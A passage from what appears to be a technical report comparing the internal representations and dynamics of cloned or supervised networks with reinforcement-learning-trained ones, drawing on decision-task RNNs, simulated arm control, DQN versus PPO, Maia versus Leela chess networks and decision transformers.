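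The networks are recurrent, meaning they carry a list of activations, called the hidden state, from one time step to the next. Their output can therefore depend on earlier observations.

### A decision that depends on a cue

*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes the monkey experiment on which the most direct comparison is based. The monkeys watched moving coloured dots, and a cue indicated whether to judge the direction of motion (left or right) or the colour (red or green).

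In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained networks of 250 units on an abstract version of the task. At each step, the network receives seven numbers: a fixation signal, two context cues, and two numbers for each of two stimuli. The difference between a stimulus's two numbers is its coherence. The sign of the coherence determines the right answer, and a small coherence is hard to detect because the inputs are noisy. The network first waits during a fixation period, then receives the stimuli, then has to retain the relevant information through a delay before it answers.

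One set of networks was trained with PPO, the RL algorithm that Langosco and colleagues used in CoinRun, and the other by minimising cross-entropy, which is the −log π(a|s) loss of behavioural cloning. The cross-entropy targets were to keep fixating at every step before the last, and then to make the correct choice. Training stopped when a network reached 95% accuracy, so the two sets had similar scores. Kononov and colleagues trained many networks in each condition, which shows how much networks trained the same way differ.

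The supervised networks are clones in the mathematical sense, because a demonstrator who never made a mistake would produce exactly these target actions, but they have no human habits or errors to copy. They also don't face the problem of drifting into unfamiliar situations, since nothing in the task as described lets a network's choices change the next stimulus. Both sets of networks therefore train on the same kinds of input, which removes a common difference between cloning and RL.

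The two training signals are also closely related. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the network gives the correct answer with probability p. Averaged over the answers the network might give, the policy gradient is p · ∇log p, while the supervised gradient is ∇log p, so on any single trial they point in the same direction but differ in size. The reward-based update is 90% as large as the supervised one at p = 0.9 but only 10% as large at p = 0.1, so supervised training puts relatively more weight on trials the network is likely to get wrong. PPO also learns from random samples of its own answers, limits how far each update can go, and trains a value estimate alongside the policy. If the trained networks differ, any of these differences in training could be the reason.

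### Settling down or oscillating

An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network settles into when its input stays the same. Kononov and colleagues looked for attractors by leaving the stimulus on longer than in a normal trial.

The network's update rule makes the attractors easy to analyse:

h(t+1) = ReLU(W · h(t) + input)

Here h is the hidden state, W holds the recurrent weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as the same units stay active, the network is linear, and the eigenvalues of the weights between those units determine how a small disturbance changes over time. If the largest eigenvalue has absolute value 0.9, the disturbance shrinks to about 12% of its size in 20 steps, and the activity returns to a stable fixed point. A pair of complex eigenvalues also makes the disturbance rotate. If their absolute value is 1.05, it spirals outwards, growing about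 2.7-fold every 20 steps until some units switch on or off and the equations change. The activity can then keep circling without settling, and it is quasi-periodic if the cycle never repeats exactly.

Kononov and colleagues classified an attractor as a fixed point if the largest eigenvalue was below 1 in absolute value, and as quasi-periodic if the largest eigenvalues were a complex pair with absolute value above 1. The second condition shows only that the fixed point is unstable, which would also be true of a network with an exactly repeating cycle or chaotic activity. Kononov and colleagues do show an example of a network settling into a steady rhythm.

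After PPO, many networks oscillated, particularly when the stimulus was ambiguous. The supervised networks settled into fixed points for nearly every stimulus. The share of oscillating attractors was significantly higher after PPO in both this task and a simpler decision task. Kononov and colleagues chart these shares but don't give percentages.

The difference also depended on the range of the networks' starting weights, which were drawn at random between −δ and δ. A larger δ led to many more oscillations after PPO but had almost no effect after supervised training. Kononov and colleagues interpret this to mean that reward-driven exploration uses the network's initial richness, while supervised training removes it.

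Another possibility is that PPO only preserves oscillations that were present before training. For a random matrix of this kind, the largest eigenvalue has an absolute value of about δ√(n/3), where n is the number of active units. If half of the 250 units are active, this value passes 1 when δ is about 0.15, and most eigenvalues of such a matrix are complex. A network with initial weights drawn from a wide enough range may therefore oscillate before any training. Counting the oscillating attractors in each network before and after training would help to tell whether PPO creates or only preserves them.

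Kononov and colleagues think the oscillations help the network weigh ambiguous evidence, because they appear mostly for ambiguous stimuli and coincide with better performance. They haven't tested this by suppressing the oscillations and measuring accuracy. They also showed the stimulus for longer than usual, so in a normal trial the network may answer before its activity settles into a cycle.

### Balanced and uneven groups of neurons

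In the same analysis, Kononov and colleagues sorted neurons by when they are active. They held the stimuli constant at each point of a 44-by-44 grid of coherences, let the network settle, and recorded whether each neuron was active in one context, both or neither. They then assigned each neuron to the closest of four templates: silent, active for positive coherence in the relevant stimulus, active for negative coherence, or active for any nonzero coherence.

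The positive and negative groups were about equal in size in PPO networks but usually uneven in supervised networks with similar accuracy. Every neuron is assigned to the group with the nearest template, however poor the fit, so some of this unevenness could come from neurons that fit none of the four templates well.

During PPO training, accuracy jumped from chance at about the time these two groups appeared and the network acquired two stable fixed points, one for each answer. Kononov and colleagues also found in the weights of a PPO network that neurons in the same group excited each other, while the two groups inhibited each other. With this wiring, the group that gets ahead suppresses the other, so the network makes a definite choice.

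Supervised networks can also develop two stable decision states, so this part of the description holds for both kinds of network. Kononov and colleagues argue that equal groups make PPO networks more robust, but they report no test of robustness.

### Controlling a simulated arm

In *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning*, Codol, Krishna and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to control a biomechanical model of a primate arm, a task where the network's actions do affect what happens next. They trained some networks by supervised learning and others by RL, then compared the networks' activity with recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys making the same movements.

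The networks in *A context-free model of savings in motor learning*, for example, receive the target's position, a signal to start, and feedback from the arm. Visual feedback is delayed by 70 milliseconds and muscle feedback by 20 milliseconds. The networks output a stimulation level for each of six muscles.

Supervised learning in this setting trains the network to reduce the distance between the hand and where it should be. The arm model is a set of equations, so the training program can calculate how each muscle command contributed to that error, and nobody has to record the correct commands. Behavioural cloning would use recorded commands but no model of how they move the arm.

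*Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) shows how much this knowledge of the body matters, in a simpler task where a network's activity moves a cursor directly. Its supervised rule uses an estimate of how each neuron affects the cursor. The network can learn with a partly correct estimate, and it learns faster with a better one. The RL rule, which has no such estimate, relies on random noise in the neurons' activity and strengthens whatever changes are followed by more reward.

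In their conference abstract, Codol and colleagues report that the RL networks "best matched" the monkeys in the geometry and dynamics of their neural activity. The revised preprint, *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning*, makes the stronger claim that only the RL networks matched. The result depended critically on the simulated limb having realistic biomechanics, so the training signal alone doesn't explain it.

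Geometry here means the shape that a population's activity traces out during a movement. A network's units don't correspond one to one with a monkey's neurons, so their activity cannot be compared unit by unit. The group's measures included canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of each population's activity that correlate most strongly with each other.

Two networks can have similar geometry and still work differently. For example, their activity might follow the same curve during a reach, but after a small disturbance to that activity, one might return to the curve while the other stays displaced. *Beyond Geometry*, by Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, points out that recurrent networks compute through their dynamics and introduces a separate method for comparing those dynamics.

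Similarly, the supervised arm networks cancelled disturbances, while the RL arm networks tended to preserve them. A standard measure of this is the Lyapunov exponent λ. The distance between two nearby states changes over time roughly as e^(λt), so with λ = −0.1 per step, a difference shrinks to less than 1% of its original size in 50 steps. If λ is zero, the difference persists, and if λ is positive, it grows and the network is chaotic. The supervised networks had negative exponents, while the RL networks had exponents close to zero, a regime known as the edge of chaos.

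This result agrees with Kononov and colleagues' finding that supervised networks settle more firmly. The two groups used different tasks and different kinds of output, so their agreement on this point is better evidence than either result alone.

Codol and colleagues then perturbed the movements. Monkeys and RL networks adapted over the short term in very similar ways, and the supervised networks did not. The reward objective may not fully explain this difference. An RL network has to try varied commands, so its arm probably strays from the ideal path more often during training, which gives it practice at recovering. Training a supervised network with random pushes to the arm would show whether that practice is enough to produce similar adaptation.

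### Resemblance to a brain

The match with monkeys is only evidence about how brains learn if the networks are otherwise reasonable models of a brain. In *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, Bu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) question whether they are, because such networks usually start from random weights and train directly on one task, whereas an animal's motor cortex has already learned many movements.

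Clones trained on a person's recorded actions can also predict that person's brain activity. For *Behavioral imitation with artificial neural networks leads to personalized models*, Kemtur, Paugam and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of four people while they played the video game *Shinobi III*, and trained a clone of each player on the game images and button presses. The clones predicted their own player's actions with 62% to 68% accuracy, compared with about 35% for clones of the other players. A linear model predicted each player's brain activity from their clone's activations, and explained up to 35% of the variance in a brain region.

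A player's own clone predicted that player's brain activity significantly better than the clone of the most similar other player in 6% of regions for one person and in 26% to 37% for the other three. The player's own clone also did better than an untrained network of the same architecture in about 40% of regions. Learning to copy a person therefore gave the network activations more in common with that person's brain activity. Kemtur and colleagues did not train an RL network on the same game, so we don't know whether one would have predicted the brain activity better or worse.

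Another well-known model belongs to both categories. *The embodied brain* (2026) describes a "virtual rodent" that Aldarondo and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to imitate the recorded movements of real rats, while *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) calls the same training imitation learning. Both labels are reasonable, because the recordings show how the rat moved but the network has to learn how to make the simulated body move that way. The network's activity predicted activity in the rats' motor cortex and striatum, but that match could come from the reinforcement learning or from the recorded movements the network was rewarded for reproducing.

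### Two RL algorithms that group states differently

Each experiment so far has used only one RL method. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, 2026) found that two standard RL algorithms can produce very different internals even when both solve the task.

DQN learns the value of each action (its expected return) and picks the action with the highest value. PPO adjusts the action probabilities directly and uses its value estimate only to make those adjustments less noisy.

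Consider a grid of four squares with the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right. From the top-left square, the agent should go right. From the bottom-right square, it should go up. The best actions differ, but if we reflect the grid along its diagonal and swap "up" with "right", the two squares become the same problem. In general, a transformation g is a symmetry of the task if it leaves every transition probability and reward unchanged:

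P(s, a, s′) = P(g·s, g·a, g·s′) and r(s, a) = r(g·s, g·a)

A network could treat these two squares as similar because they are symmetric, or it could group squares by the action they require, which would put these two far apart.

Halvagal and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to find out which grouping a network uses. They recorded the network's activations in every state and computed the cosine similarity between the activations for each pair of states. They compared the average similarity of symmetric pairs, and of pairs that share a best action, with the average over all pairs. The method doesn't require the units of one network to correspond to those of another.

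The main task was a maze from a mouse experiment, with six left-or-right choices on the way to the goal. The DQN and PPO networks received the same images and had the same layers up to their outputs. Symmetric states had similar activations only in the DQN network, and states with the same best action had similar activations only in the PPO network.

Most pairs belong to only one of the two groupings, so this result isn't an artefact of overlap between them. Only 2.4% of all pairs of states are symmetric, while 30% share a best action. About 1.5% of pairs are both, which is 62% of the symmetric pairs but only 5% of the pairs that share a best action. A network that groups states by symmetry will therefore show some similarity between states with the same best action, but symmetry can't explain PPO's grouping.

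DQN and PPO also differ in their data, since DQN reuses old experience while PPO trains on what its current policy has just done. To test whether this mattered, Halvagal and colleagues trained Deep SARSA, which learns values like DQN but from its own current behaviour like PPO. They used a smaller maze, retraining DQN and PPO on it as well, and found that Deep SARSA grouped states by symmetry. What the network learns to predict therefore seems to matter more than where its data come from.

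They found the same pattern in Pong and in CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), although the symmetry effect was weaker, especially in Pong. They caution that symmetric states in the maze also have the same value, so DQN may be grouping states by value, which would produce the symmetry. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had a similar mismatch between its policy and its value estimate.

The grouping may affect how well training on one task transfers to another. When Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one Atari game and then another, the earlier training generally helped DQN but mostly had no effect on PPO or hurt it. DQN gained most when it moved from Space Invaders to Breakout, whose layouts have the same mirror symmetry, and did badly when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong, which is symmetric about a different axis. These results show only a correlation, because the algorithms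 also differ in other ways.

### Where a clone would fall

The training objectives suggest that a clone should resemble a network trained with PPO. The cloning loss contains no payoffs, so a clone must separate states that call for different actions, but the loss does not directly train it to group states with equal values. This inference is untested because Halvagal and colleagues' main experiments did not include a clone.

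They also described the maze in text to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model trained largely to predict text. States with the same best action had similar activations however they described the maze. Symmetric states stood out only when they drew the maze as a tree in text characters, not when they listed its connections. But the model was solving the maze from instructions rather than from training on it, so these results are only weak evidence about a clone trained on recorded runs.

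A direct test would be to record the DQN agent's choices, train a new network with the same layers to copy them, and run the similarity analysis on both. If the inference is right, the clone would choose the same actions as its teacher but organise states more like the PPO agent does. Researchers who studied the clone to learn how the DQN agent works would reach the wrong conclusion. A clone trained on DQN's numerical values, rather than on its choices, would be more likely to preserve the teacher's grouping of states.

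A clone could resemble PPO in this respect and still differ from it in others. Kononov and colleagues' supervised networks were trained on the actions of a perfect decision-maker, yet they settled into fixed points, whereas PPO networks oscillated. Similarity analysis measures which states a network represents similarly, while attractor analysis measures how its activity changes over time, so agreement on one doesn't imply agreement on the other.

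### What carried over between the networks

Attractor analysis and comparisons with motor cortex worked on both supervised and RL networks, so these methods transfer at this scale, but several findings do not. An earlier study, *Dynamics of recurrent neural networks with piecewise linear activation function* (Kononov, Maslennikov and Nekorkin, 2025), examined how RL-trained networks solve the context-dependent task. Supervised networks can also form two stable decision states, but they do not show the same oscillations or evenly sized groups of neurons. The evidence on similarity analysis concerns different RL algorithms, and even among these the main finding about DQN does not hold for PPO.

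None of these studies measured how often a tool gives the right answer on each kind of network, so they provide no evidence about whether a tool that is reliable on one kind is reliable on the other. They also used small networks, each trained on a narrow task from random weights. The effect of initial weight width suggests that the starting point could matter a great deal. When engineers clone a policy before training it with RL, RL starts from the clone's weights and may preserve its dynamics, as PPO may have preserved the oscillations here. Kononov and colleagues suggest instead that RL could enrich a solution first learned by supervised training, but they have not tried it.

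## Chess networks that predict human moves and chess networks that learn from self-play

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Maia has nearly the same network design, but it learned by predicting the moves of people playing online. Researchers have looked for human chess concepts in both kinds of network. However, the networks differ in strength, and the later versions also differ in size and architecture. AlphaZero also isn't a pure case of reinforcement learning, because its policy learns by imitating a search.

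### Training AlphaZero and Maia

The AlphaZero network receives a position and outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and a prediction of the game's result (the value). Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to choose a move. It follows one line of play after another from the current position, favouring moves that the policy rates as probable or that have led to good predicted results, and counts how often it tries each move. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) analysed a training run in which the search followed 800 of these lines, called simulations, for every move of self-play. Training then adjusted the policy towards the search's move counts and the value towards the game's result. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program based on the same method.

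*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, which was trained on human games from the website Lichess instead of self-play games. Maia consists of nine networks, each trained on 12 million games between players in one rating band, with the bands running from 1100 to 1900. Under chess ratings, often called Elo ratings, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. Each network's policy is a behavioural clone of the players in its band, and it plays without search.

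Maia also has a value output trained on the results of the human games, and this training shapes the layers that the value output shares with the policy. So if researchers find that Maia's network represents who is winning, they can't conclude that copying human moves was enough to produce that representation.

### Matching human moves

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested each program on about 500,000 positions per rating band and counted how often its top choice was the move the person had played. Stockfish, a conventional engine that relies on fast search, matched 33% to 41% of moves, depending on the players' ratings and its search depth. The best version of Leela reached 46%. The Maia networks scored between 46% and 53%, and each did best near the rating band it had trained on, but one version of Leela matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

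Maia is much weaker than a fully trained Leela, but strength does not seem to explain the difference. The test included weaker versions of Leela, taken from earlier in its training, and none of them matched weak players' moves well. The weakest never matched more than about 26% of human moves, so making a self-play network weaker did not make its mistakes human. This is the closest chess has to a controlled result, since the architectures are similar and the test positions are the same, although Maia's training differed in both the positions and the moves it learned to predict.

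Strength still has a large effect on which moves a network chooses. The strongest Leela picked the same move as the Maia trained to imitate 1900-rated players, who are good amateurs, in 63% of positions. It matched a mid-strength Leela, also trained by self-play, in only 48%.

Adding a small search to Maia lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search shifts the policy towards stronger moves, which people often don't find. Later work found that search can slightly improve accuracy if a penalty keeps it close to the human-trained policy, much like the KL penalty in reward training.

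Two successors have improved on Maia. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that receives both players' ratings as inputs. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The table gives the share of human moves matched in each group's tests.

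| Network | Tang and colleagues' test | Monroe and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Best Leela version | 44.5% | not tested |
| Maia | 51.4% | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| Maia-3 | not tested | 57.1% |

Part of Maia-3's lead comes from its input, which includes the seven previous positions as well as the current one, while Maia-2's includes only the current one. In a smaller version of Maia-3, this history added 1.4 points. No network could get close to 100%, because even a single player doesn't always make the same move in the same position.

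Move-matching favours the network whose top choice is most often right, even if its probabilities are poor. In the earlier example where demonstrators pick A 60% of the time, a network that always picks A matches 60% of their choices, while one that reproduces their 60/40 split matches only 52%. Tang and colleagues also measured perplexity, which does depend on the probabilities. Maia-2 scored 4.07, so on average it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely moves. The best of the original Maia networks scored 4.67.

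### Self-play as imitation of a search

AlphaZero's policy loss has almost the same form as the cloning loss:

loss = −Σ search(a) · log π(a), summed over the legal moves a

Here search(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to move a. Suppose the policy gives moves A and B 50% each, and the search visits A 700 times and B 100 times because A leads to positions with better predicted results. The loss is then lowest when the policy gives A 87.5%. Unlike a policy-gradient update, this update is not multiplied by a reward. Game results affect the policy indirectly, by training the value output, which guides the search and shares most of its layers with the policy.

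In this report's terms, this is distillation from a teacher that combines the network with a search, so the teacher improves as the network does. It also resembles DAgger because the teacher labels positions from the learner's own games, although the search, rather than the policy alone, chooses the moves in those games.

The Leela network that most interpretability studies use is even closer to a clone. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was trained by supervised learning on search results from an earlier model. Monroe and colleagues trained a strong network, Leela-CF, in the same way, from a fixed set of self-play games. It became stronger than the network that generated the games, which is possible because the games also contained the results of search. In early experiments, they found that networks trained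 on games from two teachers with different architectures played about equally well. They concluded that the strength of the teacher's play matters far more than its architecture.

A chess network can become strong without self-play data. Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on Stockfish's evaluations, and it reached high strength without search. In a tournament run by Monroe and colleagues, the largest of Ruoss and colleagues' networks had a rating of 2299, compared with 2374 for Leela-CF when Leela-CF played the top move of its policy. The Ruoss network evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the best, so it used about 56 times as much computation per move as Leela-CF. Neither network received any reward during its own training. Both learned from labels produced by searches, which had already done much of the computation needed to find good moves.

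Maia and Leela therefore differ mostly in what they are trained to imitate, which is people's moves for Maia and a search's choices for Leela. Reward feedback improved the search that Leela imitates, but differences between the two networks don't necessarily come from training on reward itself.

### Human concepts in both kinds of network

McGrath and colleagues investigated whether AlphaZero's network, which never trained on human games, represents concepts that people use in chess. They defined each concept as a function of the position. For example, the bishop-pair concept is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 if not. Other concepts take a range of values, such as Stockfish 8's evaluation of the position or its score for king safety. The researchers trained linear probes to predict these values from the activations after each of the network's 20 blocks,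 at many points during the network's million training steps.

For the numerical concepts, the researchers scored the probes with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation barely worked early in training, but scored above 0.75 in the middle of the network after 64,000 training steps. As controls, the researchers ran probes on the raw input and on random targets. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activations than from the raw input. A second training run produced very similar results.

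One of the concepts was whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. The probes predicted this more accurately in later blocks, and McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead. In all 12 of the most extreme cases where the probe rated White's position too highly, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish can leave such captures out of its evaluation because its search extends through exchanges. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network's evaluation has to account for the capture.

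Tang and colleagues applied this probing strategy to Maia-2. The network's first layers process the board without the players' ratings, and attention layers then combine the result with the ratings. The researchers probed the activations just before and just after these attention layers. The probes after the attention layers predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation better when the network received a higher rating. The rating made little difference to how well they predicted simpler facts, such as whether the player had two bishops or could capture the opponent's queen.

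These concepts appear in both kinds of network. McGrath and colleagues could read queen captures and the overall evaluation from AlphaZero. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) reports that they also found the bishop pair, most clearly in AlphaZero's middle and late layers. So the method and some of the findings transfer. But the overlap is weak evidence about what cloning alone teaches, because Maia-2 was trained directly to predict things close to some of the concepts that the probes found. Besides its value output, it has an auxiliary output trained to predict the legal moves, the piece that the person captures and whether the move gives check.

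Tang and colleagues also found that the probes did worse after the attention layers than before them, and suggest that Maia-2 may be adjusting for the imperfections of human players. But McGrath and colleagues saw similar drops in AlphaZero, where information about threats and the balance of pieces peaked in early layers, then became much harder to read. Since AlphaZero had no human mistakes to copy, a drop in the late layers is not enough to show that a network is imitating weaker play. The rise with the requested rating is better evidence, because the same network represents the evaluation more clearly when predicting stronger players.

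Other tools work on the clones too. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry has a clear meaning. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained such autoencoders on Maia-2 and used 93 labelled chess concepts to help choose between them. Maia-2's moves and predicted results barely changed when the autoencoders' reconstructions replaced the original activations. Monroe and colleagues used a related tool on Maia-3 and found features for forks (one piece attacking two others) and pins, often active on the squares involved.

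### Look-ahead in Leela

A network could choose strong moves by recognising patterns in the current position, or by working out what will happen after the move. Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's policy network looks ahead in this way without search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and like Maia-3 it treats each square as a token. Its attention heads copy information between squares.

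Jenner and colleagues needed positions that are hard to solve from patterns alone. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a much smaller network didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count these as the first, second and third moves. If Leela looks ahead, the information that makes the knight move good might be stored on h4, where the rook will land.

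For activation patching, they made a second version of each puzzle with one small change, such as an extra pawn. The change had to make the original solution a bad move according to Leela while hardly affecting the smaller network's output, so that patching would target computation that Leela does and the smaller network doesn't. They then patched activations from the altered version into Leela's run on the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time.

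In early layers, the largest effect came from patching the square the researchers had changed, and in late layers it came from patching the square where the first move lands. In the layers between, patching the square where the third move lands had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

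They also found an attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. An attention head has one weight for each pair of squares. When they set this head's weight between those two squares to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect.

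Many other heads attend along the paths a particular piece can take. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. Such blocking lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

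Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. The probe learns to score each square by comparing its activations with those on the first move's landing square. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

These results come from selected puzzles, so they don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the head in layer 12 mattered most when the first two moves landed on the same square and the third on a different one. In some other types of puzzle, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh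 moves, and evidence that Leela considers more than one line of play.

### Correct moves that Leela discards

Leela doesn't always play the move that its internal look-ahead supports. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations from each layer through Leela's output layers to see which move the network would have chosen at that point. In many puzzles, the right move was the top choice in a middle or late layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 such cases and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. The look-ahead appeared to work normally in these cases. For example, a probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved.

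Most of the discarded solutions were sacrifices, and Leela usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a preference for safe play in the late layers. To test this, they steered the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the discarded solutions. The steering also caused some new errors, but it raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4% on a separate set of 10,000.

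The researchers also ran the training search on these puzzles to see which moves the network would have been trained to play. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training objective did not favour the quiet move. More likely, the network learned to prefer safe moves because they are usually right in self-play games, and it applies that preference even in the rare positions where they are wrong.

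Both Leela and Maia-2 can therefore contain a more accurate evaluation of a position than their moves reflect. Maia-2's task requires it to predict weaker moves when it models a weak player, whereas Leela's weaker moves are errors in copying the search. A researcher who found a good evaluation in the middle layers of either network could overestimate how well it would play.

### Changing the requested rating in Maia-3

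Because Maia-3 receives a rating as an input, researchers can vary the strength of play while the architecture, training data and weights stay the same. Litman used this to study which layers matter as the rating rises from 700 to 2500. The network had eight layers with 16 attention heads each. For each head, Litman removed its output and measured the change in the score of a chosen move, then calculated the average depth of the effects:

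average depth = Σ (layer × size of effect) / Σ (size of effect)

Suppose a head in layer 2 has an effect of 0.6 and one in layer 5 has an effect of 0.2. The average depth is 2.75. If the deeper head's effect grows to 0.8 and the other stays the same, the average depth rises to about 3.7.

Knight forks of the king and queen roughly followed this pattern. One head in layer 2 kept a nearly constant effect, while two in layers 5 and 7 grew four to eight times stronger. At a rating of 2500, these two accounted for 30% of the total. The average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, rising at each of the 18 rating steps.

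Stronger players choose forks more often, which could make the network more confident in the move, but this does not seem to explain the whole shift. Litman found that blunders also moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper, even though they became less likely as the rating rose. A different measure, based on the layer at which a fork's score reached 75% of its final value, gave a similar result. The main experiments used only the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, though initial results suggest that the pattern also holds in a smaller and a larger one.

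The shift to deeper layers does not by itself show deeper look-ahead, since it was about as large for checkmates in one move as for checkmates in three. It was also no larger for sacrifices than for the network's best other move in the same positions, although the evidence for look-ahead in Leela is strongest for sacrifices. One of the heads that grew stronger attends along knight moves, like Leela's knight heads. Finding such heads in both networks suggests that neither self-play nor human data is necessary for them to form. But both architectures have extra components that help attention follow the geometry of the board, and these components may account for much of the similarity.

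The experiment shows that requested strength alone can change which layers are important, so any comparison between Maia and Leela has to account for it. If late layers mattered more in Leela than in a Maia network playing at 1100, researchers would need to test Maia at higher ratings before attributing the difference to Leela's training signal.

### Testing a human-trained network for look-ahead

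No published study appears to have run Jenner and colleagues' look-ahead test on a network trained to predict human moves. Maia-3 would be a natural choice because, like Leela, it has a token for each square and scores moves by their starting and landing squares. The test would need puzzles that Maia-3 and Leela both solve and a weaker network doesn't, and both would need to see the same altered versions of those puzzles. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from the positions.

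If the landing square of the third move also had a large effect in Maia-3, a network would not need a search to imitate in order to learn look-ahead. Strong players calculate before they move, and learning to predict their moves could be enough to produce some of the same calculation in a network. The finding about Leela would then also hold for a network trained on human games, at least for this kind of puzzle. Maia-3's training on game results might also contribute, so a version without the value output would be worth testing.

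A negative result would be harder to interpret, because Maia-3 has only eight layers to Leela's 15 and learns from fast games in which people often miss tactics. Repeating the test at several requested ratings would help. If look-ahead appeared at 2500 but not at 1100, its absence at 1100 would reflect the players the network was imitating, not a limit of cloning.

Training networks for the purpose would be better still. Researchers could train two copies of the same architecture on the same human positions, one to predict the person's move and the other to predict a search's visit counts, so that only the labels differed. A third copy, trained on search labels for self-play positions, would show the effect of the positions. To separate the effect of the labels from that of playing strength, researchers could weaken the search until the second network played no better than the first. The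 Ruoss network is another candidate because it imitates a search that didn't come from self-play. Jenner and colleagues think it may also have learned to look ahead, since it is similar to Leela in architecture and strength.

Even this set of networks would not include one trained directly on reward. Leela's look-ahead developed under supervised training on the output of a search, which is evidence that imitation can produce look-ahead when the expert searches. Training directly on reward can also produce planning, as other researchers have found in agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. We don't yet know whether training on human moves is enough to produce look-ahead in chess.

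## Grid worlds: a transformer trained on an agent's recordings, and agents trained by reward

A grid world is a small simulated environment, such as a maze, in which an agent moves from square to square. Researchers have analysed the internals of both cloned and reward-trained policies in grid worlds, including transformers trained on recordings of an RL agent. None of these studies analysed a clone together with its own teacher, so they allow only loose comparisons across different tasks and architectures.

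### Imitation with a requested return

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turned return-conditioned imitation into next-token prediction. They write each recorded episode as a sequence:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here s is the state, a is the action, and R is the return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. A transformer learns to predict each action from the tokens before it. For discrete actions, the loss is −log π, as in behavioural cloning. When the network acts, the user sets the first return-to-go, and the program subtracts each reward from it as rewards arrive.

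Chen and colleagues illustrate this with random walks on a graph, where each step gives a reward of −1 until the walk reaches the goal. If some recorded walks from a node reached the goal in two steps and others in four, prompting the network with a return of −2 makes it choose the actions of the shorter walks. The network can find the shortest path this way without any expert recordings.

On nine datasets of simulated walking robots, the decision transformer scored 74.7 on average, where 100 is an expert's score. Plain cloning scored 46.4, and CQL, an offline RL method, scored 63.9. Much of the gain over cloning seems to come from selecting good recordings. On one dataset taken from an agent's training history, plain cloning scored 4.3 and the decision transformer scored 36.6, but a clone trained on only the best 10% of the data scored 40.8.

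Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2024), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that decision transformers did much better than plain cloning and CQL when rewards were rare and the data was poor. CQL did best when the data was poor and there was a lot of randomness, which fits with return-conditioned imitation being weak when returns depend on luck.

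### A one-layer transformer that avoids obstacles

Joseph Bloom (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, analysed a very small decision transformer. The agent's task is to reach a green square while obstacles move around at random. Reaching the square earns a reward of up to 1, which shrinks the longer the agent takes. Walking into a wall or an obstacle earns −1 and ends the episode. Bloom trained an agent on this task with PPO and kept the episodes it generated during training, so the recordings include failures as well as successes.

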